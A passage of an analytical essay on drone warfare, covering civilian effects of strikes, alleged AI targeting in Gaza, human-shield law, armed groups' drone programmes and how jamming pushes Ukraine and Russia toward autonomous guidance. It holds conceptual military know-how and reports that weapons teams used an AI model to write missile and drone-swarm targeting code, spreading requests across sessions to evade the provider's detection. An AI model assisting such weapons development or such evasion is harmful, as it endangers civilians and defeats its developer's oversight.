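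Civilians also move in response to drone strikes. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) tracked mobile phones near 74 strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 4,500 subscribers left the area for at least a day, and roughly a quarter stayed away for more than a month. People fled even when a strike killed no civilians.

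### Softer targets

Gartzke and Walsh think that fighters in a city turn on civilians because they don't know the ground and face more police. Rigterink attributes attacks on civilians to the loss of leaders who restrained their fighters. Her evidence is mixed. Attacks on civilians rose after a leader's death, but her civilian category includes 99.8 percent of all attacks, so this is almost the same finding as the overall rise. The increases in attacks on private targets and in unclaimed attacks are more informative. But claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also rose, which fits a group that wants to show it is still strong.

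Anger over civilian deaths seems to matter less than critics of drones expected, at least in Pakistan. Gartzke and Walsh found that such deaths had no discernible effect on terrorism. In interviews that Butt (2019) reviews, Aqil Shah found no significant effect on recruitment.

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal philosopher Paul Kahn argued more broadly that soldiers may kill one another because each poses a risk to the other. If one side fights without risk, that justification weakens, and that side's use of force starts to resemble policing, which may target only the guilty. The other side, unable to reach soldiers, has a strong incentive to attack civilians instead. Gartzke (2019) similarly observes that people used to have to expose themselves to harm in order to harm others, and that drones have begun to change this.

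Critics have disputed both Kahn's moral argument and his prediction. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting for a just cause has a duty to spare its soldiers needless risk, so removing the pilot is a moral gain. An incentive to attack civilians also does not justify attacking them. The prediction fits poorly with al-Qaeda, which bombed embassies and destroyed the World Trade Center before any drone had fired at it. In Pakistan, militants could still reach many soldiers and police, and kept attacking them.

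Kahn's prediction would fit better if a state replaced nearly all its exposed troops with machines. Few wars have come close to that. Even then, the weaker side could attack bases, factories or local allies instead of civilians.

### Lavender and the Gospel

When fighters give up phones and mix with civilians, the stronger side can either strike fewer targets or accept more mistakes. American drone crews carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen on people whose behaviour looked suspicious but whose names they did not know. According to Horton, the US government then counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless evidence later cleared him, which hid many possible errors.

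The most detailed allegations about targeting software concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, described two decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Lavender, the subject of their April 2024 report, rates people by how closely their data resembles that of known fighters.

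Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. A sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean some 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program signalled when a marked man had gone home, and the army often bombed him there with his family.

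Israel's army denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of approved targets. The army said analysts had to verify each target independently and commanders weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

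The two accounts conflict most directly over how analysts used the software's output, which outsiders cannot check. Separate reporting supports the claim that limits on civilian deaths were loosened. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. Because people set those limits, better software would not have changed them.

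Hiding can increase targeting errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose software rates a million people, 30,000 of them fighters. It detects 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list has 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so 26 percent of the names are wrong. The fighters then change their habits, and the software detects only 60 percent of them. The list now has 18,000 fighters and the same 9,700 civilians, so 35 percent of the names are wrong. If commanders want 27,000 fighters on the list again, they must lower the threshold for marking someone as a fighter. If that raises the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, the list will include 29,100 civilians, more than half the total.

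An Israeli intelligence commander's book, which +972 cited, suggested treating frequent changes of phone and address as signs of a militant. Fighters who fear surveillance do make these changes, but the Yemeni phone records suggest that families whose homes have been bombed make them too. Such signs become less useful for identifying fighters as fighters get better at living like displaced civilians.

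It is less clear that hiding caused the errors in Gaza. The officers described intense pressure from their superiors for more targets after the October attack, which might have produced a long, carelessly compiled list whatever Hamas did. An autonomous weapon that selected and attacked people using such a profile would remove even the 20-second check.

### The law on human shields

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids both sides from using civilians to protect a military objective from attack. It also requires them, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas. A fighter who sleeps at home is not necessarily using his family as shields, because the offence requires intent to prevent an attack.

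Under the protocol, a violation by one side does not release the other from its obligations to civilians. An attacker must still verify the target, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the ban on human shields and the duty of proportionality are also customary law, which binds both countries and armed groups.

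Lawyers disagree about how to count human shields when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The usual view is that involuntary shields count fully as civilians, but Britain's military manual lets a commander take the enemy's unlawful conduct into account, which may mean tolerating more deaths. Voluntary shields are harder to classify. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that people who voluntarily shield fighters are taking a direct part in hostilities, whereas the Red Cross would generally treat them as civilians unless they physically obstruct an attack.

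A commander using an autonomous weapon has to weigh the expected harm to civilians largely before launch. The commander can estimate who is in one house at one time, but that estimate no longer applies if the target walks into a crowded clinic. Software that recognises the target may have no way to assess the danger to civilians in the clinic. Fighters who move among civilians therefore limit where and for how long an attacker can lawfully let such a weapon search.

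### A weapon that need not defend itself

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because waiting could be fatal. A machine can wait, and if the car holds a bomb, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. The United States made a similar case to the CCW's expert group in 2018. Brookings' *Why Drones Work* (2013) argues that sending troops instead of remote-controlled drones could lead to firefights in which civilians die.

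The argument is good for checkpoints and house searches, but it supports uncrewed weapons in general more than autonomous ones, because the operator of a remote-controlled weapon is already safe and can wait before firing. Autonomy helps mainly where jamming or distance makes remote control impractical.

Keeping the crew safe also did not prevent the most serious errors in the drone campaigns, which were mistakes about who people were. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew was in no danger, but commanders feared for the troops at Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members three days earlier. The same pressure to fire early would apply to a machine that guards people.

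An army would also have to keep its weapons programmed to hold fire while the enemy learned to exploit that restraint. If a weapon never fires at a car with children in it, fighters have a reason to travel with children. The army could keep the rule and let some fighters through, or relax it and lose the humanitarian benefit. Commanders would find it easier to choose well if they had not already promised that the weapons would stop every attack.

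## How armed groups acquired drones of their own

Al-Qaeda's fighters in Pakistan could do little against drones except hide. A few years later the Islamic State, the armed group that seized much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria in 2014, was flying its own. These drones were not autonomous weapons, because operators steered them by remote control. But they are still the best evidence of how quickly an armed group can copy a richer opponent's technology and where that copying tends to stall.

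### The Islamic State over Mosul

In October 2016 Iraqi forces set out to retake Mosul, the largest city the Islamic State held. The group flew more than 300 drone missions during the battle, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. It preferred the DJI Phantom, a Chinese camera drone that had sold on Amazon for about $650 in 2013, and its workshops also built larger aircraft. On one day it flew more than 70 drones, many of them armed, and nearly halted the Iraqi offensive. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said the group had tactical superiority in the air over Mosul, even though American jets controlled the sky higher up.

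Islamic State's drones did little direct damage for a battle that lasted nine months. *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) reports that they destroyed at least 56 Iraqi military vehicles and killed or wounded more than 100 soldiers. The drones probably had more effect by surprising soldiers who had no good way to stop them, and by supporting other weapons. An Australian general described one attack in which the group used drones to scout for and direct infantry, mortars and armoured car bombs.

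American soldiers fared much better, partly because the US Army had started preparing early. Brown and his co-authors credit the Asymmetric Warfare Group, a small Army unit for which all three had worked. In a 2008 exercise, the unit dropped dummy munitions from modified commercial drones on American troops, who could not stop them. In early 2015 it bought the drone models the Islamic State was using, then armed and tested them in Virginia at about the time the Islamic State was doing the same in Syria. From May 2015 it trained more than 200 Iraq-bound soldiers a week in Kuwait to recognise and stop small drones.

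No single device worked against every drone, so units combined radars, commercial jammers and modified air-defence weapons that nobody had designed to work together. American forces also hunted the people who built and flew the drones, because the Islamic State could not easily replace their skills. The group switched to larger and more expensive drones in 2016 and 2017, but it was losing territory and could not keep the programme going.

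By the end of 2020, no Islamic State drone had directly killed an American soldier. Comparing this record with Iraqi losses probably overstates the value of the Army's training, because Iraqi troops did most of the street fighting and so were the nearest targets. Jammers could bring down individual drones, but the group could keep launching more as long as it held workshops and supply routes.

### Counting the attacks

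The most detailed public count, *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), records 1,122 drone attacks by armed groups and drug cartels between 2006 and 2023, nearly all of them after 2016.

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 252 | 35 | 129 | 105 | 206 | 116 | 265 |

The Islamic State carried out almost all the attacks in 2017 while defending Mosul and Raqqa, its Syrian capital. It lost both cities that year, and in 2018 the number of attacks worldwide fell by 86 percent. No other group was flying armed drones on a similar scale.

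The later rise came mostly from groups with ties to Iran. The Houthis, who rule much of northern Yemen, account for 431 of the attacks, compared with 257 for the Islamic State. Their war with Saudi Arabia probably explains much of the 2021 peak, and a truce in 2022 probably explains much of the dip that followed. The Houthis, Hamas, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and Iran-linked militias in Iraq and Syria carried out most of the attacks in 2023, many of them after the Gaza war began that October.

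Haugstvedt's dataset misses many attacks because it includes only those that became public with enough detail to record. Brown and colleagues report 60 to 100 Islamic State drone attacks a month at the peak in 2017. Even at 60 a month, the group would have passed Haugstvedt's total for the year in little more than four months. A second database, cited by the research firm Development Services Group, lists 810 attacks from 2018 to September 2024, which is close to Haugstvedt's 856 for 2018 to 2023. But it attributes about 1,300 deaths to them, while Haugstvedt, who had casualty figures for only about half the attacks, found 494 since 2006. Such gaps could explain smaller changes from year to year, but the collapse in 2018 and the recovery are too large for them to explain.

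Armed groups aimed half of the recorded attacks at military targets, which fits poorly with Kahn's prediction that people facing weapons that pose no risk to their users will attack civilians instead. The Houthis are the main exception. They carried out all the recorded attacks on merchant ships, 88 percent of those on civilian airports and most of those on energy sites.

### The Houthis and their supplier

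Hezbollah, with Iranian support, was the first insurgent group known to have a drone programme, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026). In 2006 the group sent three armed drones towards Israel, and Israeli jets shot them all down.

The Houthis' long-range drones work much like cheap, slow cruise missiles, and the group often launches them alongside missiles to complicate the defence. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia and briefly shut off about 5 percent of the world's oil supply. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) notes that most Western analysts assumed some Iranian involvement. According to European Security & Defence, Houthi strikes led Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to seek the 2022 truce.

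Between November 2023 and January 2025, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles and drones, saying they wanted to end Israel's war in Gaza. They sank two ships and killed four sailors (Baldor, 2025, *Trump administration strikes on Houthi rebels have cost $200 million*). They also used uncrewed boats packed with explosives, probably fishing vessels or speedboats converted with Iranian kits. One that helped sink the cargo ship *Tutor* in 2024 carried two mannequins, and the ship's crew mistook it for an ordinary fishing boat.

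In July 2026 the Houthis announced a ban on Saudi-linked shipping and claimed further attacks on merchant ships and Saudi energy sites, as Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim downed Saudi drone; Red Sea tanker reports close splash* (2026) reported. In September they captured the port of Mocha and an island in the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim downing Saudi armed reconnaissance drone in Yemen's Marib* (2026).

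The Houthis also became good at shooting down enemy drones. In March 2025 the United States began daily strikes on the group, relying on MQ-9 Reapers to find many of the targets. It lost seven Reapers between 31 March and 22 April, probably to Houthi fire. By then, US officials had confirmed 15 losses since October 2023, while the Houthis claimed at least 22, according to SOFX's *Houthis Shoot Down 3 More US Reaper Drones in Yemen* (2025). The confirmed losses equal about 5 percent of the Air Force's Reaper fleet, which Good Morning America put at roughly 280.

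The true number of MQ-9 Reapers shot down may lie between the two counts. In September 2024 the Pentagon called a Houthi claim of ten "not accurate" but refused to give its own figure (ABC News, *US military acknowledges Yemen's Houthi rebels shot down 2 MQ-9 Reaper drones*).

Autonomy would not have saved these aircraft, because a missile can hit a slow aircraft at a known height just as well when software chooses the aircraft's targets. Replacing a few expensive drones with many cheap ones, a change that often comes with autonomy, might help the stronger side.

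### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

A US destroyer can shoot down a Houthi drone with an SM-2 missile, which costs about $2 million. The drone costs somewhere between $50,000 and $200,000, by European Security & Defence's estimate. If one missile is enough, the defender's cost-exchange ratio is

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000} = 10 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 40$$

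The United States therefore spends $10 to $40 for every dollar the Houthis spend, or twice that if the ship fires two missiles at each drone. The most extreme ratio, 15,000 to 1, comes from an American general, David Perkins, who warned in 2017 against shooting down $200 drones with $3 million missiles.

The ratio for the Reapers is harder to work out, because the price of the Houthis' missiles is not public. If one missile in four brings down a Reaper worth $28 million, the missiles could cost up to $7 million each before the Houthis spent more than they destroyed, and theirs are very likely much cheaper. Iran also supplied at least some of the weapons, including the one that brought down a Reaper in February 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Houthis Shoot Down Third MQ-9*. As with the Soviet and Chinese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the side that used them may not have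 paid for them.

These ratios look terrible for the United States partly because they leave out the value of what the destroyer is protecting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile stops nine drones in ten and that a drone nobody shoots at hits the ship half the time. Firing a $2 million missile then prevents a hit 45 percent of the time, so it is worth the money if a hit would do more than 2/0.45, or about $4.4 million, of damage. A hit on a warship or a loaded tanker could easily cost more than that, before counting the crew.

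The ratio also doesn't account for how much each side can afford. At 40 to 1, a defender with 40 times the attacker's budget spends the same share of it as the attacker does, and one with 400 times the budget spends a tenth of that share. Brown and colleagues argue that the US Army could tolerate a high ratio against the Islamic State because it had so much more money. Cheap jammers also brought the ratio down.

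A richer country can buy more missiles, but it can't get them to a destroyer right away when the ship runs out. If a destroyer has 60 suitable missiles and fires two at each drone (again, invented numbers), it has to leave and reload after 30 drones. Those drones would have cost the Houthis between $1.5 million and $6 million.

The biggest omission from a comparison of missile and drone prices is probably the attacks' effect on people who were not fighting. As of late April 2025, the Houthis had not hit any US warships, so by the usual measure the Navy's defence worked. They had also sunk fewer than 2 percent of the merchant ships they attacked. Yet traffic fell sharply on a route that normally carries about $1 trillion of goods a year, because shipping companies did not want to risk their ships. The comparison also omits the Houthis' own losses to retaliation, which by then included hundreds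 of fighters and several leaders, according to the US military.

If the United States sent cheap autonomous drones over Yemen instead of Reapers, the Houthis would be the ones firing expensive missiles at cheap aircraft.

### Has any armed group used an autonomous drone?

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that an armed group has used drones that select their own targets. Forces allied to a recognised government carried out the disputed Kargu-2 attacks in Libya, which may not have been autonomous. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that fully autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024, but that was a one-off test on the Ukrainian state's side of the war.

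An armed group could have let a drone choose its own target without anyone noticing, since the wreckage may not reveal whether a person or the drone made the choice. But groups like the Houthis eagerly advertise new weapons, so their silence is some evidence that they have not done this.

The closest known case also comes from Yemen. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a team in the north of the country that used the company's model Claude to write guidance software. The team was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It ran several copies of Claude in separate roles, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The team test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours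 to find out why.

The rocket was meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight. This is terminal guidance, which does not necessarily involve selecting the target. Anthropic found no evidence that the team had fielded a working weapon. It also did not attribute the work to the Houthis, although they control the area, as AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield* notes.

A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of small attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state, but it was not an armed group either. There is no sign that the swarm ever flew.

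### What holds armed groups back

Components are probably the smallest obstacle, at least for a prototype. The team in Yemen used the kind of computer found in phones as a flight computer, and export controls are hard to enforce on parts that consumers also buy. Getting enough parts for thousands of drones is much harder. According to European Security & Defence, militants in West Africa still need time to build supply networks even for ordinary drones.

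Training data is a harder problem. The war in Ukraine has made combat footage plentiful on the internet, and the Russian freelancers copied it to train their software. A group in the Sahel would find far fewer pictures of its enemy's vehicles. It could film some with its own drones, but the software would still have trouble telling the two sides apart if both drove the same pick-up trucks.

AI models can now write much of the guidance software, though not yet reliably. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote code to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle that an operator had already marked. Code by Claude Opus 5, the best performer, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 percent of launches and a moving one on 47 percent. The rate fell to 8 percent when the vehicle was a drab colour, and no model's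 code consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run without a company watching, hit the target on only 1.6 percent of launches across all settings. Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, since a real team would add human engineers, better cameras and web research. But the test left out the harder step of deciding what to attack, which the operator had already done.

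A simulation can't replace flight tests, which are difficult to hide. An opponent's surveillance drones may spot the tests and follow the engineers home. Using an AI company's model also risks exposure. The team in Yemen spread its requests over many sessions to disguise the project, but Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts. By then the team had built simulation tools that worked offline, so the ban may only have slowed the team down. The Islamic State's experience suggests that losing a few engineers would damage a group's drone program more than losing an account.

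Many groups also have little need for autonomy so far. A refinery or an airport does not move, so a drone can fly to its coordinates without having to recognise it. In the Sahel, remote control by a human operator is cheap and works well enough against an army with few jammers. Autonomy becomes more useful when the target moves or the other side jams effectively.

Autonomous navigation has raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and let less skilled operators fly them, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. These gains would appeal to an armed group with few trained pilots.

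### Buying, building and being supplied

Buying drones is the easiest way for armed groups to start. In 2020, only three armed groups, all backed by Iran, had military-grade drones, but 40 had used drones of some kind, including commercial models, according to Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*. Groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State in the Sahel increasingly use drones to attack army positions and gather intelligence, Al Jazeera reported in *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026).

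A shop-bought drone can carry only a small explosive, and the other side can buy better drones. In Mali, Tuareg rebels have dropped munitions on army bases from small quadcopters, but there is little evidence that this has changed how they fight. The Malian army has at least 17 much larger Turkish drones, and the rebels can do little about them.

A group that builds its own drones can make larger ones and doesn't depend on a seller. In January 2018, drones made of plywood and plastic attacked Khmeimim, Russia's main airbase in Syria, though Russia says it stopped them. But a workshop needs space, time and a few people with rare skills, all of which are hard to keep when the opponent has air power. The Islamic State built drones on a large scale only while it ruled cities.

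A state supplier can provide longer range, heavier warheads and training that few groups could develop alone. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 54 percent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia killed three US soldiers at a base in Jordan, the first American troops recorded as killed by an enemy drone. Islamic State had flown hundreds of drone flights without killing any. But a group with a state supplier depends on a government that has its own aims and may one day make peace. The Houthis have reduced this risk by combining all three routes. They use Iranian designs and kits, make some weapons locally and buy Chinese quadcopters.

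Armed groups seem most likely to get autonomous weapons from states. A government can collect the training data, run the tests on its own ranges and hand over a finished weapon, so the group would only need to learn how to launch it. But the government would risk having its software captured and copied, and being blamed for whatever the weapon attacked. A state that wants to deny involvement might therefore hold back its best system, or provide a simpler one assembled from parts anyone could buy.

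## Ukraine and Russia: jamming, autonomous guidance and the answers to it

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had far more aircraft, missiles, artillery and money than Ukraine. Ukraine made up part of the difference with cheap drones. Russia jammed them, and Ukraine looked for drones that jamming could not stop. Although Ukraine is the weaker state, Russia has been working on the same problems, and most inventions have spread to both armies. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones were making about 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov wants an "Army of Robots", so he may overstate the role of drones.

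### Cheap drones, then jammers

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it into the target using live video from its camera. Ukraine began making these drones in large numbers in 2023, when it was short of artillery shells. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country could build four million drones a year. For 2026 Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros to buy nine million, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. If all of them are delivered, that would be nearly 25,000 a day.

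An FPV drone needs one radio signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back the picture. If a jammer drowns out the first, the pilot can't control the drone, and if it drowns out the second, the pilot can't see where the drone is going. Longer-range weapons usually also need satellite navigation, which is easy to jam because the signals are very faint when they reach the ground.

RUSI, the British defence institute, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In February 2025 it estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, because of bad weather, faulty parts and inexperienced pilots as well as jamming. Jamming also made expensive Western weapons less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the effectiveness of the satellite-guided Excalibur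 artillery shell had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent within six weeks as the Russians adapted their jamming.

Both sides first responded to jamming by changing radio frequencies, but each side's jammers soon covered the other's new frequencies. A more lasting solution had to work without the radio link, at least near the target.

### Drones on a cable

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024. A thin glass fibre unwinds from a spool behind the drone and carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Ukraine copied the idea. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

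The cable's spool is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller charge or flies a shorter distance. The fibre can catch on trees and wires, and its length limits how far back the crew can stay. Each drone still needs a trained pilot for the whole flight.

But the pilot keeps full control until impact, so the National Guard's switch to cable is good evidence that jamming does not automatically lead an army to adopt autonomy.

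### How a drone steers itself

The other answer was to automate some of the drone's flying. This involves two separate tasks, navigating to the area and hitting a particular object there.

A drone without satellite navigation can navigate with a camera that views the ground. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the terrain along the route. In flight, the computer compares each camera frame with the previous one to estimate how far the drone has moved, and periodically matches the view below with a stored picture to correct the estimate. If the estimate drifted by 1 percent of the distance flown (an invented figure), it would be off by 500 metres after 50 kilometres, and one good match would remove the error. Fog, snow, darkness and open water make matching harder.

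Hitting the object is the job of terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law:

1. A pilot flew the drone by radio towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road.
2. The pilot selected the car on a video monitor.
3. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. Its software, a neural network trained on hours of combat footage, recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects.
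4. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car while its computer kept correcting the course.

A drone's computer can take over from the pilot for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A small jammer mounted on a vehicle is strongest close to the vehicle, where the drone no longer needs the pilot. To stop the drone, the jammer has to break the link before the pilot can lock on to the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukrainian drones increasingly finish an attack after jamming has cut the link.

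In the test, the pilot decided what to attack and when, and the computer only calculated the route, so the Lupynis used in this way is not an autonomous weapon. A small exception in practice is that tracking software can lose its target and switch to a similar vehicle nearby, in which case nobody has chosen what the drone hits.

The same hardware could do more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that such software can also navigate without a human or choose a target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the American-funded Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot. Whether a drone is autonomous may therefore depend on which functions its crew switches on.

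### When jamming makes autonomy worth buying

Jamming changes the price at which self-steering pays for itself. Let a piloted drone cost *c* and hit its target with probability *p*. Adding terminal guidance costs *g* and raises the probability to *q*. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate, so guidance is worth buying if

$$\frac{c+g}{q} < \frac{c}{p}, \quad \text{or} \quad g < c\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)$$

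The table uses $500 for the plain drone and 75 percent for *q*, the middle of the range CSIS reported for Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation. The rate in the last row is close to the one CSIS gave for drones without autonomous navigation. The other rows are invented cases with less jamming.

| Hit rate of the piloted drone | Most that guidance is worth per drone |
|---|---|
| 60% | $125 |
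| 45% | $333 |
| 30% | $750 |
| 15% | $2,000 |

A guidance computer that costs $300 is a waste of money while pilots hit 60 percent of the time. It becomes a bargain once jamming pushes them below about 47 percent. The side doing the jamming has then created the market for a drone it cannot jam in the same way. (The sum leaves out the pilots' time, which favours guidance further because it lets less skilled people fly.)

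A countermeasure against remote control can be a reason to adopt autonomy, and this is the most important result of the war for anyone forecasting how military autonomy will spread. The title of Valle (2026), *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Norwegian for "Jamming forces the emergence of AI drones in Ukraine"), makes the same connection.

The evidence shows only that jamming can encourage autonomy, though. Jamming also made it worth paying for a cable or a better radio. Russia has put cameras on its long-range drones and linked them in mesh networks, where drones relay signals to one another, so that crews can strike precisely in Kyiv (Moroziuk, *'Very difficult to defeat'*, 2026). Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite equipment (Militarnyi, *Researchers*, 2026). Autonomy looks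 most attractive where these alternatives fail, for instance beyond the reach of a cable.

A weaker state has another reason to want drones that need no communications link, because a foreign company may own the link. Ukrainian crews use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. In November 2026, speed restrictions on the service covered all Ukrainian-held territory and areas along the front. After three days, all missions that relied on it had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska, including those of crews hunting Russian drones. A supplier's restriction affects a crew much as enemy jamming does, and a drone that needs no link protects against both.

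### From June 2025 to December 2026

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published Kateryna Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. It found that both armies were adding machine vision to drones but still relied mostly on human operators, and that neither had fielded AI-guided drones on a large scale.

Half of that finding is now out of date. By August 2026 both sides were using machine vision at scale to lock on to targets that an operator had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis. A human still almost always chose the target.

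The clearest exception came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones, a cheap winged type called the Molniya, had picked their final targets themselves. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a system.

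The investigators reached their conclusion partly because the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and a group of about six flew without sending any radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets (Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored terrain images and see from its code which objects it had learned to recognise. They believe an operator sent each drone to a site such as a petrol station, where it looked for something like a propane tank.

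The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without an antenna, so this does not show that it chose a target. The evidence that it chose one is the code, which outsiders know mainly from Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report.

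If the officials are right, the Molniya fits the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, although the software chose only which part of the petrol station to hit, after a person had chosen the station. The drone hit a wall instead, and its debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Better recognition software might not have saved them, because a person had decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

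This was probably not a single experiment, since Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones at Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the attack, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Many of those detectors work by picking up radio signals, so defenders who rely on them get no warning of a drone that emits none, and they can't jam it either.

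Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reported that a one-off Ukrainian test in about 2024 killed two Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry. But Ukrainian soldiers who use AI-guided drones say people still decide whether to attack (Radio Europa Liberă, *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026).

On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska reported on 5 December that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. She cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using cities as a test range. Over 48 hours Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down but their cameras work best, and residents' videos show how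 well the drones did. Luzghin's explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the timing, which could also be explained by the fact that daytime attacks frighten people and stop them working.

By late 2026 terminal guidance had become common. Software was also repeatedly being used to select targets, but this use was still experimental, and there is no public count of attacks in which software chose the target. McAuliffe (2026) fears in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Valle doubts that armies want full autonomy even where it is technically possible.

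Both may be right, but about different places. Near the front, Russian and Ukrainian troops are close together and often drive similar vehicles, so a drone that chooses its own targets may attack its own side. In Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, the attacker has no troops of its own to hit, but many civilians live there. If armies adopt autonomy first where it is safest for their own soldiers, they will use it over their opponents' towns before they use it near the front.

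### Nets, smoke and interceptors

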